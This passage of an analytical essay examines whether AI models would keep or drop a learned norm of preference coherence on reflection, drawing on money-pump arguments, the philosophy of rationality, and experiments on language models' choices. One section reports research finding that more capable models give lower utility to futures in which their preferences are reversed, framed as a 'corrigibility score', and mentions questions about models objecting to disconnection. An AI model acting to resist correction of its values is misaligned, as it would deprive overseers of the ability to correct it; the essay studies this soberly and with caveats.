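Reflection here means examining one's preferences and standards and keeping, revising or dropping them. If the missing experiment showed that models learn coherence as a norm from writers who object to inconsistency, a model capable of reflection might work out where the norm came from. Whether the norm survived would depend partly on whether there is a good reason to keep it, and philosophers disagree about that even for people.

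### The debunking argument

In *Rationality versus normativity*, Broome (2021) describes a man who carefully ties his tie every weekday morning because his upbringing taught him to. He has never thought about the rule. He makes a mistake by the rule's standard if he leaves the house without a tie, but he may have no reason to wear one, and he needn't believe he has a reason.

An agent that learned consistency from text could be in the same position. It values consistency because the people it learned from did, and it would have valued inconsistency if they had praised that instead. Its conviction is not evidence that consistency is worth anything, so if it has no other grounds for the norm, it has no reason to keep the norm.

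This argument is weaker than it sounds, because a model learned arithmetic the same way. If all its text had given 7 × 8 as 54, it would have learned that. But people who multiply wrongly run into trouble with bills and floor tiles, so most text gives the answer as 56, and a model that doubts this answer can check it by counting seven rows of eight. The origin of a belief or norm can stop an agent's own confidence from counting as support for it, but there may be other support. The man with the tie, for example, might find out that his employer sends people home for not wearing one.

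Consistency among preferences is harder to check than multiplication, which can be checked by counting objects arranged in rows, so it needs a different kind of defence. An instrumental defence is that incoherent agents do worse, and a constitutive one is that an agent without some coherence has no preferences at all.

### Does foresight protect an agent with a cycle?

The instrumental defence usually relies on money pumps. The agent described earlier preferred a mug to a pen, a pen to a candle and a candle to a mug, and would pay $1 for each swap. If it knew the dealer's whole series of offers in advance, it would stop after one trade. In *Money Pump with Foresight*, Rabinowicz (2000) argued that even an agent with this foresight can be exploited if the dealer keeps repeating any offer it refuses. But he had to assume that the agent would trust itself to choose rationally even after making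 an irrational choice, and an agent in that position might well doubt itself.

*A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) removed this assumption by letting any trade end the series. The agent starts with the mug and knows it will get up to three offers. It can first pay $1 to keep the mug. If it refuses, it can swap the mug for the pen. If it refuses that too, it can swap the mug for the candle. An agent with foresight works backwards from the last offer.

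| Offer | If it accepts | What it expects if it refuses | What it prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candle for the mug | candle | mug | candle |
| Pen for the mug | pen | candle | pen |
| Pay $1 to keep the mug | mug, less $1 | pen | mug, less $1 |

So it pays a dollar at the start for a mug it could have kept for free by refusing everything. If a difference of a cent doesn't change its preferences, a longer series can make it pay over a million dollars.

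Foresight therefore doesn't protect the agent against every dealer. One objection is that the argument still needs a dealer. Gustafsson answers that a possible dealer is enough, because the argument is aimed at the structure of the agent's preferences. Paying the dollar is sensible given those preferences. The agent can't keep the mug for free because, with cyclic preferences, it can't rely on itself to refuse the pen and the candle later.

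This is a good argument that something is wrong with the agent, but it is no longer an instrumental one. An agent that never meets the dealer loses nothing, and finding and repairing its cycles takes effort. Kiesewetter, in *Review of Fitting Things Together*, points out that instrumental defences all have to show that coherence serves some further aim in each particular instance, which is very hard to do. Broome (2007), in *Is rationality normative?*, rejects the idea that we have reason to be rational because it helps us achieve some of the things we ought to achieve. An agent that trades with strangers could still adopt coherence as a policy, since it can't tell which of its cycles a dealer will find. But the policy would give it little reason to repair a cycle it knew to be harmless.

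The agent could also keep its cyclic preferences and protect itself by resolving in advance to refuse all three offers, then doing so. Rabinowicz accepts that nobody can exploit such an agent, but he argues that rationality doesn't require this resolve, because rationality applies to actions one at a time. Gustafsson similarly assumes that only the options still open to an agent should affect its choice. An agent that rejects this assumption escapes the money pump, but at the last offer it has to turn down a candle that it prefers to its mug. If it always does this, its preference for the candle no longer guides its choices.

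Agents with incomplete preferences are harder to exploit with a money pump. Suppose an agent prefers the mug to the pen and the pen to the candle, but has no preference between the mug and the candle. A dealer could offer it the mug or the candle, hope it takes the candle, then charge it a cent to upgrade to the pen and another cent to upgrade to the mug. An agent with foresight would see that taking the candle leads to the mug less two cents, and would take the mug at the start. Thornley's policy of never choosing an option that ranks below one already turned down would also protect it. So even where there are dealers, the instrumental defence supports avoiding cycles much more strongly than it supports ranking every pair of options.

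As Grace pointed out, the agent might also not see its trades as a loss. It prefers the mug to the mug minus $1, but it also prefers the mug minus $1 to the pen, the pen to the candle, and the candle to the mug. An agent with no objection to cycles could ask why the first preference should count for more than the other three combined.

Most agents have a good reason to object to losing a dollar for nothing. A dollar has many uses, and an agent whose other preferences are coherent can name one it would have preferred. The instrumental defence can therefore persuade a mostly coherent agent to make the rest of its preferences coherent. It would be much less persuasive to an agent whose preferences were cyclic throughout, because that agent could also describe any loss as a series of improvements.

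A cycle can waste an agent's thinking time even without a dealer. An agent choosing among all three items might settle on the mug, notice that it prefers the candle, switch to the pen, switch back to the mug, and repeat the cycle. This version of the defence suits a model that reasons at length before it answers. But the agent could also end the loop by treating the three items as equally good, or by stopping once it had considered each of them. The wasted time therefore gives it a reason to have a stopping rule, but only a weak reason to rank the items.

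### Is some coherence part of having preferences?

The constitutive defence would make the debunking argument irrelevant, because an agent can't drop a norm that it has to follow to have preferences at all. The philosopher Alex Worsnip gives a careful version in *What is (in)coherence?*. He uses "coherence" more broadly than the rest of this discussion, for fit among attitudes of any kind, including intentions. On his account, a set of attitudes is incoherent when having them partly consists in being disposed to give up at least one of them under full transparency. Full transparency means that the agent knows and consciously believes that it has all of them, without self-deception.

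Worsnip's example is a philosopher deciding how to spend Saturday. He prefers working on his new article to volunteering at a homeless shelter, because the article is important and he can stay in his pyjamas. He prefers volunteering to watching old episodes of *Friday Night Lights*, because choosing television would be callous. And he prefers television to working on the article, because writing is hard and he has had a long week. It is easy to understand how someone could have this cycle of preferences while thinking about two options at a time, but if he announced all three preferences at once, we would think he was joking. Worsnip thinks the philosopher would feel pressure to resolve the conflict, and that if he felt none, he would have only desires that each count for something, rather than preferences that take everything into account.

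Some assumption of this kind seems necessary for understanding anyone. When Tim, who intends to drink a beer, heads for the fridge, we infer that he believes there is beer in it. We could instead suppose that he believes the fridge is empty and the beer is in the garage, but that belief wouldn't fit with his intention and his walk to the fridge. Worsnip takes the idea from the philosopher Donald Davidson, who argued that we have to assume people are rational to interpret them at all. In Worsnip's narrower version, we need to assume only that Tim tends towards coherence when his own mind is clear to him. We needn't assume that he has good reasons to drink beer, since it might be making him miss a court hearing.

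However, this defence supports only limited coherence. It allows cycles among comparisons that the agent never considers together, and a model never considers its survey answers together if each question comes in a fresh conversation. It doesn't support completeness, because a person with no preference between law and music can reflect on this at length without feeling that she has contradicted herself. The independence condition fails Worsnip's test if many people calmly keep both of their answers to Allais's lotteries after seeing that they conflict. He also allows the disposition to vary in strength, to account for people who judge that they ought to do something but knowingly don't intend to.

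An agent might also say that it knows its preferences are cyclic and is keeping them. Worsnip replies that we needn't believe it, because any theory of what preferences are will imply that some people misdescribe their own. For example, someone may sincerely report a preference when they have only a wish.

That reply protects the account from counterexamples, but it also leaves an agent with little reason to change. Suppose the philosopher accepts that he has three desires and no real preferences about Saturday. He might then act on whichever desire the situation brings up, and behave exactly as he did before. To give him a reason to change, Worsnip would have to show that having preferences is better than having only desires, and that doesn't follow from the definition of a preference. On Worsnip's account, though, if a model keeps all three answers after seeing that they form a cycle, those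 answers didn't express preferences.

### Is there any reason to be coherent?

In *Why Be Rational?* (2005), the philosopher Niko Kolodny argued that we have no reason to be coherent as such. His challenge begins with how people deliberate. Someone who wants to know whether it will rain looks at the forecast and the sky. She doesn't ask whether believing it will rain would make her beliefs more coherent, and it would be odd to weigh that against the evidence. Once she has considered the evidence, coherence seems to give her no further reason to believe one thing or the other.

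Kolodny also had to explain why incoherence feels like a mistake. According to his Transparency Account, the pressure comes from reasons the agent already thinks she has. Someone who believes she has conclusive reason to see a doctor, but doesn't intend to go, feels pressure from what she takes to be a medical reason, not from an additional demand for coherence. Jason Bridges, in *Rationality, Normativity, and Transparency*, argues that this explanation fails and, separately, finds Kolodny's denial problematic.

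Kolodny's view would imply that a reflective agent should look again at hospitals, forests and museums and stop worrying about how its preferences relate to one another. If it has misjudged one of the three, it should correct the mistake, which may remove the cycle. Otherwise it has nothing to correct, even though its preferences still form a cycle.

According to Kiesewetter, Worsnip argues in his later book, *Fitting Things Together* (2021), that when values have no common measure, an agent's reasons may separately permit each of three preferences that together form a cycle. Worsnip concludes that the cycle is irrational for some reason other than a failure to respond to reasons. Kiesewetter isn't sure that it is irrational. He points out that preferences usually go with judgments about which option is better, and three such judgments can't all be well supported if they form a cycle. He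 also thinks money pumps give us strong prudential reasons not to act on cycles. That leaves cycles that involve no judgment about what is better and never lead to action, and he thinks we could give up the intuition that these are irrational if a good theory required it. Many of a model's answers to hypothetical questions might fall into this last group.

Broome's position is between Kolodny's and Worsnip's. He argues that being rational is a different property from doing what one has reason to do. A person who intends to drink a glass of what she takes to be gin is equally rational whether it contains gin or petrol, because rationality depends only on her state of mind. What she has reason to do can depend on what is in the glass. Separating the two properties lets us ask whether the requirements of rationality always come with reasons to satisfy them. In his 2007 paper, Broome found no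 satisfactory argument that they do, but in *Have We Reason to Do as Rationality Requires?*, a comment on the philosopher Joseph Raz, he calls himself agnostic. An agent that followed Broome would have no proof either way about whether its norm was worth keeping.

Worsnip replies to Kolodny that coherence matters at an earlier stage of deliberation. We treat whether to believe that it will rain and whether to believe that it won't as a single question. Worsnip suggests that we do so because the incoherence of believing both is a reason to treat that combination as off-limits. Once we have narrowed the options to the coherent ones, we choose between them on their merits, which is why coherence seems to play no part.

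In a review of *Fitting Things Together*, Way (2022) suggests a simpler explanation. Someone wondering who will win the World Cup doesn't consider believing both that Brazil will win and that France will, because they can't both win. That fact about football is reason enough, so she doesn't need a further reason about her own mind.

The corresponding fact for preferences is less obvious, but there is one in at least some cases. If the article, the shelter and the television are all available on Saturday, the philosopher will prefer another option to whichever one he chooses. This gives him a reason to sort out his preferences before he has to choose among all three. He doesn't have this problem if he only ever has to choose between two of them.

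Kiesewetter questions why we should believe in Worsnip's reasons of coherence at all. He sees no better argument for them than for the claim that the rules of grammar give us reasons to speak correctly even when an ungrammatical sentence would be just as clear, which few people would accept. Saying that it is correct to exclude incoherent combinations doesn't help, because a move can be correct in a game although nobody has any reason to make it, for instance when you could save a life by making a different one.

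Worsnip partly anticipated the comparison. In the earlier paper, he gives Victorian etiquette, the Mafia's code and French grammar in 1931 as examples of real requirements with no authority of their own. He thinks coherence differs because no convention created it. But a norm that a model learned from the conventions of human writers looks a good deal like etiquette, so the norm's origin does matter here. The comparison would not apply to the part of coherence that comes with having attitudes at all, but it might apply to the stricter requirements of decision theory.

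Way prefers to say that the incoherence of a set of attitudes is itself a reason against having them. This view is neater, but an agent that already doubts the norm will want to know why it should accept it. Daoust (2020) observes that it may be easy to show that we ought to have some consistent combinations of beliefs, but that it has proved difficult to show this for all of them. More recently, *Structural rationality and the separateness of requirements* (2026) argues that coherence can't be isolated from the other things we want from good reasoning, such as responsiveness to evidence. If so, an agent that demands a separate reason to be coherent is mistaken about what it needs. It should ask whether it could respond well to evidence, or carry out a plan, without caring at all whether its attitudes fit together.

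### Judging the norm by its own standard

An agent that reviews its norms needs a method. A common one in philosophy is reflective equilibrium, in which one adjusts one's judgments about particular cases and one's general principles until they fit. Kiesewetter notes that Worsnip uses this method to decide what structural rationality requires, and Kiesewetter uses it to argue against him. But an agent that looks for fit among its commitments is already applying a norm of coherence, so it would be no surprise if that norm survived the review.

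Passing its own test gives a norm little support, since "Believe whatever your teachers taught you" also passes if the teachers taught it. Failing would be more informative. For example, "Distrust everything you learned from text" fails if the agent learned it from text, because it then applies to itself.

The debunking argument has the same problem. Suppose the agent concludes that it has no reason to value consistency. To drop the norm on that basis, it has to bring its attitudes into line with its judgment about its reasons, which many philosophers count as a requirement of coherence. An agent with no tendency to do this could accept every step of the argument and still value consistency. So the agent has to rely on some requirements of coherence in order to doubt the others.

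Reflection is less circular than it first appears, however, because the coherence it uses differs somewhat from the coherence under review. To reflect, an agent has to notice that it can't both keep a norm and drop it, and let its conclusions affect its attitudes. It doesn't need transitive preferences about forests and museums, or a complete preference ranking. It could use a modest standard of consistency among beliefs to conclude, without contradicting itself, that it has no reason to worry about cycles among hypothetical preferences.

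An agent reflecting on its norm of consistency would still need to avoid cyclic preferences about the norm itself. If it prefers keeping the norm to weakening it, weakening it to dropping it, and dropping it to keeping it, then its reflection has no natural end. The result will depend on which pair of options it happens to consider last.

### Three ways to repair a cycle

Even if an agent keeps the norm, it will not learn from it what to value. Hofweber and colleagues say that rationality may require a person to change incoherent beliefs without specifying how, and the same is true of preferences. The philosopher with the free Saturday can remove the cycle in his three preferences by reversing any one of them.

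| Preference he reverses | Resulting order | What he does on Saturday |
|---|---|---|
| Television over the article | article, volunteering, television | writes |
| The article over volunteering | volunteering, television, article | volunteers |
| Volunteering over television | television, article, volunteering | watches television |

Each repair changes one preference and produces a transitive order, but each puts a different option first. Transitivity gives him no grounds for choosing among them. If he were willing to reverse two preferences, he could also reach the other three possible orders.

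He could also withdraw preferences instead of reversing them, but he would have to withdraw more than one. If he gave up only his preference for television over the article, without replacing it, the cycle would be gone. But his preferences would still violate transitivity, because he would prefer the article to volunteering and volunteering to television, but not the article to television. Or he could decide that all three are equally good and toss a coin.

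Reversing the weakest preference is a reasonable way to remove a cycle, but this rule is an addition to the norm of coherence, and it can go wrong. Suppose an agent chooses writing the article over volunteering 90 per cent of the time, volunteering over television 70 per cent, and television over the article 60 per cent. Under the rule, it should reverse the last preference and write the article. But the preference an agent follows least consistently might be the one it thinks matters most. Someone who often fails to help others wouldn't usually conclude that he should stop trying. And when the three preferences are equally strong, as they were for the three equal groups of raters in the voting example, the rule doesn't determine which one to reverse.

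Without a rule, the philosopher's choice may depend on the order in which he compares the activities. Worsnip thinks it depressingly likely that he will compare the article with volunteering, put volunteering out of his mind, and then choose television over the article. If he had first compared volunteering with television, he would have discarded television and ended up writing. If he had first compared television with the article, he would have discarded the article and ended up volunteering. If he then adjusts his preferences to match his choice, he will be coherent from then on, but his values will depend on which two activities came to mind first. A model that reflected on its preferences within a conversation could settle them in the same accidental way.

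Many different values are compatible with coherence, and the number of coherent rankings grows quickly with the number of options. There are 3,628,800 ways to rank ten options without ties, and all of them are transitive and complete, including those that put cruelty first. Even if reflection made a model perfectly coherent, we would still have to find out which ranking it had reached.

### Rival norms

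Human writing also contains standards that compete with coherence. Ralph Waldo Emerson's essay *Self-Reliance* (1841) calls a foolish consistency "the hobgoblin of little minds," a line that probably appears thousands of times in a large training corpus. An agent reflecting on its norms would have to weigh consistency against these competing standards, which it learned in the same way.

One of them is ambivalence. Novels and memoirs often treat a divided mind as the honest response to a hard choice, and people who resolve the conflict too quickly as shallow. Valuing ambivalence conflicts with completeness, but not necessarily with transitivity. A woman who can't choose between caring for her father and taking a job abroad may have no preference between them, and so no cycle of preferences. In Worsnip's terms, she has desires on both sides that she hasn't turned into a preference. An agent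 that valued ambivalence could therefore satisfy a weaker norm of coherence by declining to rank some of its options.

Pluralism, the view that there are several basic values with no common measure, gives a reason for this restraint. If learning to read and living to sixty are good in different ways, a complete ranking would imply a precision that the values don't have. A bolder pluralist might accept cycles too, arguing that different values are relevant to different comparisons. For the philosopher, importance decides between the article and the shelter, compassion between the shelter and the television, and tiredness between the television and the article.

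A subtler problem is that someone who judges each situation on its own details might deny that the philosopher's preferences form a cycle. Watching television is callous when he could have been helping homeless people, but only lazy when he could have been writing. If these are two different options, he has ranked four things rather than three, and his preferences are transitive.

This move could excuse any sequence of choices, because, as Gustafsson points out, every sequence is compatible with transitivity if we may describe outcomes as finely as we like. He proposes counting two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires an agent to be indifferent between them. By this test, a mug is the same whether or not its owner considered a pen first, assuming that it would be irrational to care. But it doesn't seem irrational to care whether one is being callous. To apply the test, we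 have to decide which differences an agent may reasonably care about, which is a question about values. An agent sometimes has to answer that question before it can tell whether it is coherent.

Ambivalence and the milder kind of pluralism seem the most likely of these rivals to survive reflection, because they conflict mainly with completeness, which has the weakest support. Avoiding cycles among options that the agent is considering together has better support. It also has an advantage over its rivals, because an agent needs something like it to finish reflecting.

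### If coherence came from pursuing outcomes

An agent that was coherent because training had selected it for reaching outcomes might not value coherence at all. If it wanted to finish its programming tasks, it would treat consistent choices as a means, and learning why it makes them would be no more troubling than learning why it tests its code. The debunking argument would instead apply to its goals. It could ask why it should care about finishing the tasks, when it does so only because training rewarded it for finishing them. Money-pump arguments would also have more force, since the agent would have a use for whatever it lost.

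But as in the proposed betting experiment, an agent that treats coherence as a means should stay coherent only where it helps, while one that had accepted coherence as a norm would have some reason to stay coherent everywhere. So outcome-seeking would make coherence more reliable when the stakes are high, and a learned norm could make it more consistent across situations, as long as the agent still accepted the norm.

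Outcome-seeking also helps an agent choose among the three repairs, up to a point. If its preferences among software libraries form a cycle, it can choose the order that most often produces working code. If its preferences among its final goals form a cycle, it has no further outcome to guide the choice.

If a model's coherence comes entirely from the agreement in human text, the model has no norm of coherence to endorse or reject on reflection. Reflection might still change its opinions about forests or hospitals. That could make it more or less coherent, depending on whether the new opinions happen to fit together as well as the ones it absorbed.

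All of this assumes that an agent's conclusions about its standards change how it behaves. That is doubtful if the norm is implicit in Leibo and colleagues' sense, and so can't be changed by argument. A model could conclude that it has no reason to be consistent and still give consistent answers, or endorse consistency with excellent arguments and still change its answer when the options are reordered.

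## What happens when models and people reconsider their choices

People, too, can endorse a standard of consistency and still break it. Economists have studied what people do when they discover this, and the same methods would suit language models well. Experiments on models have mostly measured the effects of extra thinking about one choice at a time, which falls well short of reflecting on inconsistencies between choices.

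### When people learn that they have broken a rule

The statistician Leonard Savage built a theory of rational choice that includes a version of independence. When he first faced Allais's lotteries, he gave answers that violated his own theory. He then persuaded himself to reverse his preference, and wrote that in doing so he had "corrected an error". Dietrich, Staras and Sugden examine the reasoning behind this reversal in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*.

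In 1974 the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested whether other people would do the same. They gave people a version of Allais's lotteries, showed them arguments for the answer they hadn't given, and asked again. The inconsistent pattern was still the most common.

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, got a different result with a more careful design. They first asked 110 people, mostly students, which rules they wanted their choices to follow. The six rules included transitivity and independence but not completeness. The transitivity rule was roughly that if someone chose lottery A over B and B over C, the researchers would choose A over C for them. Anyone who declined the rule would make that last choice themselves. The researchers also offered the opposite of each rule, such as choosing C over A after the same two choices. Any of these decisions could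 determine how much a person was paid.

Next, everyone chose among lotteries that had led people to break these rules in earlier experiments. The researchers then showed each person every conflict between their chosen rules and their lottery choices. For each conflict, people could change their lottery choices, drop the rule, do both or change nothing.

Most people (83 per cent) chose transitivity as a rule, and 11 per cent chose its opposite. Yet 43 per cent of those who chose transitivity later broke it, and 75 per cent of those who chose independence later broke that rule. Across all six rules, people broke a rule 30 per cent of the time if they had chosen it and 24 per cent of the time if they had declined it. That difference could easily be chance, so there was no sign that endorsing a rule in the abstract made people more likely to follow it.

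Seeing the conflict had more effect. In 47 per cent of cases people changed their lottery choices to fit the rule, in 13 per cent they dropped the rule and kept their choices, and in 37 per cent they changed nothing. Nielsen and Rehbeck treat the choices that people changed to fit the rule as mistakes they were glad to correct. The cases where people changed nothing are some evidence against Worsnip's view that people who clearly see an incoherence in their own attitudes will feel pressure to resolve it, although some of those people may not have been paying attention.

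The results are compatible with Slovic and Tversky's, because the 47 per cent is an average over six rules, including some that few people would defend breaking. One such rule is to take a lottery that offers a better chance of every prize level. Revising a choice also may not always show understanding. In a shorter online experiment on independence, people who scored lower on a test of resisting quick wrong answers were more likely to bring their choices into line with the rule, though Nielsen and Rehbeck consider this only suggestive. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) points out that the few experiments of this kind all involve some "education" or "preaching".

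### How to run the experiment on a model

A language model could take the same test with a few changes. Researchers would show it the rules and their opposites, with letters in place of outcomes, and ask it to select which ones to apply to its own choices. They would then present the choices in separate conversations, where models contradict themselves most often. Finally, they would show it each conflict between its choices and a rule it selected, and let it change the choices, drop the rule, do both or do neither.

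Asking the model what it thinks of the rules would tell us little, since it was trained on many textbooks that recommend transitivity. We would learn more from how it responds to a conflict, especially if it is choosing between tasks that it then has to carry out, as in Wang and colleagues' experiments. Offering it the opposite rules would show whether it accepts any rule it is given, and presenting it with invented conflicts would show whether it gives way to any objection.

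A person who revises a choice may still remember the revision a week later, but a model's revision normally lasts only until the end of the conversation, because talking to a model doesn't change its weights. Researchers would therefore have to ask the original question again in a new conversation. If the old answer came back, the model would have corrected its text without changing its preferences. Researchers could also train the model on its own revisions and test whether its choices changed in comparisons that nobody had discussed. Without that training, even a model that reflected well would start each conversation with the same inconsistent preferences.

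### What reasoning mode changes

Ajayi and colleagues' ladder experiment tested whether improving an option ever makes a model less likely to choose it. They ran six models in this experiment with reasoning mode both off and on. Each table cell gives the percentage with reasoning off, then on.

| Model | Curves that never fall | Curves with a reliable rise | Better step chosen in direct comparisons |
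|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 → 58.2 | 86.1 → 76.8 | 95.8 → 98.5 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 → 74.3 | 82.3 → 70.0 | 98.4 → 99.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 → 58.6 | 77.2 → 66.3 | 99.0 → 99.4 |
| Opus 4.6 | 76.0 → 80.1 | 63.5 → 58.0 | 98.8 → 98.2 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9 → 74.0 | 89.6 → 74.3 | 97.7 → 94.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5 → 70.7 | 79.1 → 75.8 | 98.6 → 97.5 |

Reasoning improved five of the six models on the main measure, but it also made all six less likely to show a reliable rise in preference for an option as it got better. A flat curve passes the main test, so some of the improvement may come from models that gave the same answer however good the option was. That could be sensible if, for example, a model choosing between saving an alligator and making someone happy decides that a life matters more than any amount of happiness. It could also mean that reasoning made the models less sensitive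 to how good the option was.

Ajayi and colleagues think reasoning brings out an order the model already has but can't create one. Their evidence is that reasoning helped least on the topics where models were least coherent. GPT-5.4's score rose from 56 to 90 per cent on life and species but only from 7 to 10 per cent on religion. However, religion has a single ladder with 30 curves, so that is a rise from two curves to three. And among the three sizes of GPT-5.4, the least coherent one gained the most.

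The two modes also used different prompts. With reasoning off, the prompt asked for only "A" or "B", and with reasoning on, it told the model to take its time. More importantly, the model still saw only one pair of options at a time. It couldn't discover that it had preferred the alligator to a greater happiness and a lesser happiness to the alligator, and no prompt asked it about such conflicts. The gains therefore show that models judge single pairs more steadily after reasoning, but not that they correct conflicts between their choices.

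Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested the four von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions directly. Models from several families complied with them more often when they reasoned first. Reasoning also pushed the models towards risk neutrality, which means choosing whichever option has the higher average payout. When Qwen3 4B reasoned about a choice between a sure sum and a gamble, it switched sharply from one to the other at about the point where the gamble's average payout equalled the sure sum.

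The four conditions also allow more cautious attitudes to risk. If an agent's utility is the square root of the money, a sure $5 has a utility of about 2.2, while a 10 per cent chance of $100 has an expected utility of 0.1 × 10 = 1. The agent can therefore coherently turn down the gamble, even though it is worth $10 on average. Reasoning seems to have made the models calculate the expected value of each option and prefer the higher one. This fits the learned-norm explanation, since textbooks teach expected value as the right answer. It also fits the outcome-driven explanation, because reinforcement learning on mathematics rewards this kind of calculation.

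The preference changed easily with the character the model was asked to play. When the prompt asked Qwen3 to act afraid, it refused almost every gamble, however good. In one example from the paper, the model works out that the gamble has the higher expected value, then declines it because the user wants it to show fear. Such prompts only slightly reduced its compliance with the four conditions, so its consistency was more robust than its attitude to risk.

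### Do longer thoughts settle on an answer?

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, found that models become more "incoherent" the longer they reason. They measure error-incoherence, which is the share of a model's error that comes from variance (scatter among its answers) rather than bias (a tendency to make the same mistake every time). The results on reasoning mode use a different sense of the word, so the two findings need not conflict.

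Suppose a model writes a program that has to pass one test, and it succeeds with probability q. If we score a pass as 1 and a failure as 0, and measure error by the squared distance from 1, the average error is 1 − q. It divides into

(1 − q) = (1 − q)² + q(1 − q),

where (1 − q)² is the squared bias and q(1 − q) is the variance. The variance's share of the total is q. A model that fails one time in ten therefore has an error-incoherence of 0.9, and a model that always fails has an error-incoherence of zero. So does a model that gives the same wrong answer to every question in an exam. An agent with a firm preference cycle, which gave the same three answers whenever anyone asked, would show no variance either. The measure therefore can't tell us whether a model's preferences are transitive.

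It does measure whether reasoning leads a model to the same answer each time. The researchers collected at least 30 answers to most questions, on subjects such as graduate-level science and software repair. Error-incoherence was higher on questions that took more reasoning, as we might expect if those questions were harder. To control for difficulty, the researchers split the answers to each question at the median reasoning length. The answers with longer reasoning varied much more, although the two groups were about equally accurate. Yet when the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4.

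The two findings are compatible if models tend to think for longer when they are undecided, so that unsettled answers lead to long reasoning rather than the reverse. The researchers don't test this explanation, but they suggest that a larger budget helps because it gives a model more chances to notice errors and backtrack.

Some of the questions were about the model itself, such as whether it would object to being disconnected. Claude Sonnet 4 answered one of these differently in nearly every sample. The researchers also asked such questions without multiple-choice options, and measured how much the answers varied by turning each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Answers varied more on questions that took more reasoning. Answering these questions is closer to reflection than choosing between a kayak and a horse, and there is little sign that thinking about them at length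 leads a model to one stable view.

When the researchers averaged several of o4-mini's answers to each science question, the variance fell in proportion to the number averaged. But someone who asks a model once gets an answer from a single line of reasoning, and an agent that has already acted on one answer often can't go back and average.

### When thinking changes the values

Reasoning can change a model's preferences as well as how steadily it holds them. In the online discussion of the preference survey, Mazeika reported that exchange rates between lives came much closer to one-to-one when models reasoned before answering. GPT-4o's rate of about ten American lives to one Japanese life came from answers without reasoning.

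This shift doesn't make the model more coherent. A model that always values one Japanese life at ten American ones has preferences that fit a utility function, and so does a model that values them equally. The exchange rate alone also doesn't show what the reasoning changed. In the earlier example, with a at 0.2 in the curve a ln(N) + b, a gap of 0.46 between the two countries' curves gave a rate of ten to one. If reasoning halved the gap, because the model now gave nationality less weight, the rate would fall to about three to one. It would fall by the same amount if the gap stayed the same and a doubled, because the model now gave more weight to the number of people saved.

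Such a change could have several causes. People who write at length about the value of lives usually conclude that nationality shouldn't matter, so a model that writes out its reasoning may reproduce their conclusion along with their arguments. A model might also detect a conflict between its first inclination and a principle of equality it accepts, and follow the principle, which would be much closer to reflection. Or reasoning might change how the model interprets the question, which is plausible because rewording the prompt also made the gaps much smaller.

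A developer who studies a model's quick answers may be studying different values from the ones the model acts on after thinking. The quick answers still matter where people have models answer without reasoning to save time or money.

### Would a model mind having its preferences reversed?

Mazeika and colleagues also asked how models regard changes to their own preferences. They took pairs of outcomes whose utilities they had already estimated and, for each pair, described a future in which the model's preference had flipped. They then added these descriptions to the list of outcomes and repeated the survey.

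Suppose a model gives a kayak a utility of 1, a horse 0.8 and an asteroid strike −3. If the model came to prefer the horse to the kayak, the severity of that reversal would be 0.2, the difference between their utilities. If it came to prefer the asteroid strike to the kayak, the severity would be 4. The researchers calculated the correlation between the severity of each reversal and the utility the model gave to a future in which that reversal had happened. They called this the corrigibility score, after the AI safety term for a willingness to accept correction. A low score means that the model gives less utility to futures in which its preferences have changed more. Scores fell as models became more capable.

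Mazeika and colleagues say that this result doesn't show present models actively resisting changes to their values. The models only chose between lettered answers. Nobody was about to retrain them, and they couldn't have interfered with retraining anyway. Similarly, a person who says they would hate to become a different sort of person may still take a job that changes them.

The trend could have simpler causes. If a small model's utilities are mostly noise, so are the severities calculated from them, and noise pulls a correlation towards zero. Large models would then have lower scores even if every model disliked reversals equally. The most severe reversals are also the ones that almost anyone would dislike. Most people would think it bad for a future AI system to prefer asteroid strikes to kayaks, so a model that repeats common opinion will rank that future low even if it isn't attached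 to its own preferences.

An agent can reverse a preference and stay coherent, so the test doesn't show whether models care about coherence itself. Researchers might be able to find out with a small addition to the test, describing futures in which the model's preferences among three similar items have become cyclic. If the model ranked these futures below ones in which its preferences changed just as much but stayed transitive, that would suggest it attaches some value to transitivity, although the evidence would still be a stated preference.

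### Training a model to be consistent

Developers can train models to be coherent without waiting for them to revise their own preferences. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes penalizing a model during training whenever its answers violate the axioms of rational choice. For probabilities, the penalty is the largest profit that a Dutch book against the model would guarantee. For preferences, the penalty is calculated from shopping decisions like these, in which a model has $10 to spend each day.

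| Day | Price of bread | Price of milk | What the model buys | Cost of the other day's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | $1 | $2 | 2 bread, 4 milk | $8 |
| Tuesday | $2 | $1 | 4 bread, 2 milk | $8 |

On Monday the model could have bought Tuesday's basket and kept $2, so it seems to prefer Monday's basket. On Tuesday it passed up Monday's basket in the same way, so it seems to prefer Tuesday's. No utility function that values more over less can explain both choices. Economists measure the conflict by how far the budgets would have to shrink before it disappeared. Here they would have to shrink to 80 per cent, so the penalty is 0.2. Andrews, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) found average scores above 0.997, where 1 is perfect, for GPT-3.5 on tasks of this type. They used only two goods at a time, which makes violations harder to commit.

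A third penalty combines beliefs with preferences and applies to investments whose payoffs depend on uncertain events. For each penalty, a theorem guarantees that if no violations remain, some set of probabilities or some utility function fits all the answers. The penalties don't require anyone to label the right answers or specify which preferences the model should have.

Andrews doesn't train a model this way, but he reviews work in which training made models' probabilities more consistent. In the work most relevant to the outcome-driven explanation, Chandak and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to reward a model for forecasting real events well. Its forecasts became more consistent with one another, even though the training didn't reward consistency. This is good evidence that rewarding outcomes can produce coherent beliefs, but it doesn't carry over easily to preferences,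 because they have no true values.

Training with Andrews's penalties would teach a model to comply without persuading it that it should, so it might pass every test and still, if asked, see no reason to. Its preferences might also be perfectly coherent but terrible, as Andrews stresses. Choosing the axioms involves a judgment about values too. For example, the standard axioms forbid an agent to favour known risks over unknown ones, but some people would want a cautious AI system to do that. If developers adopted such penalties, coherence in their later models would no longer be evidence that models learn a norm of consistency from text.

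### Reflection as mutual prediction

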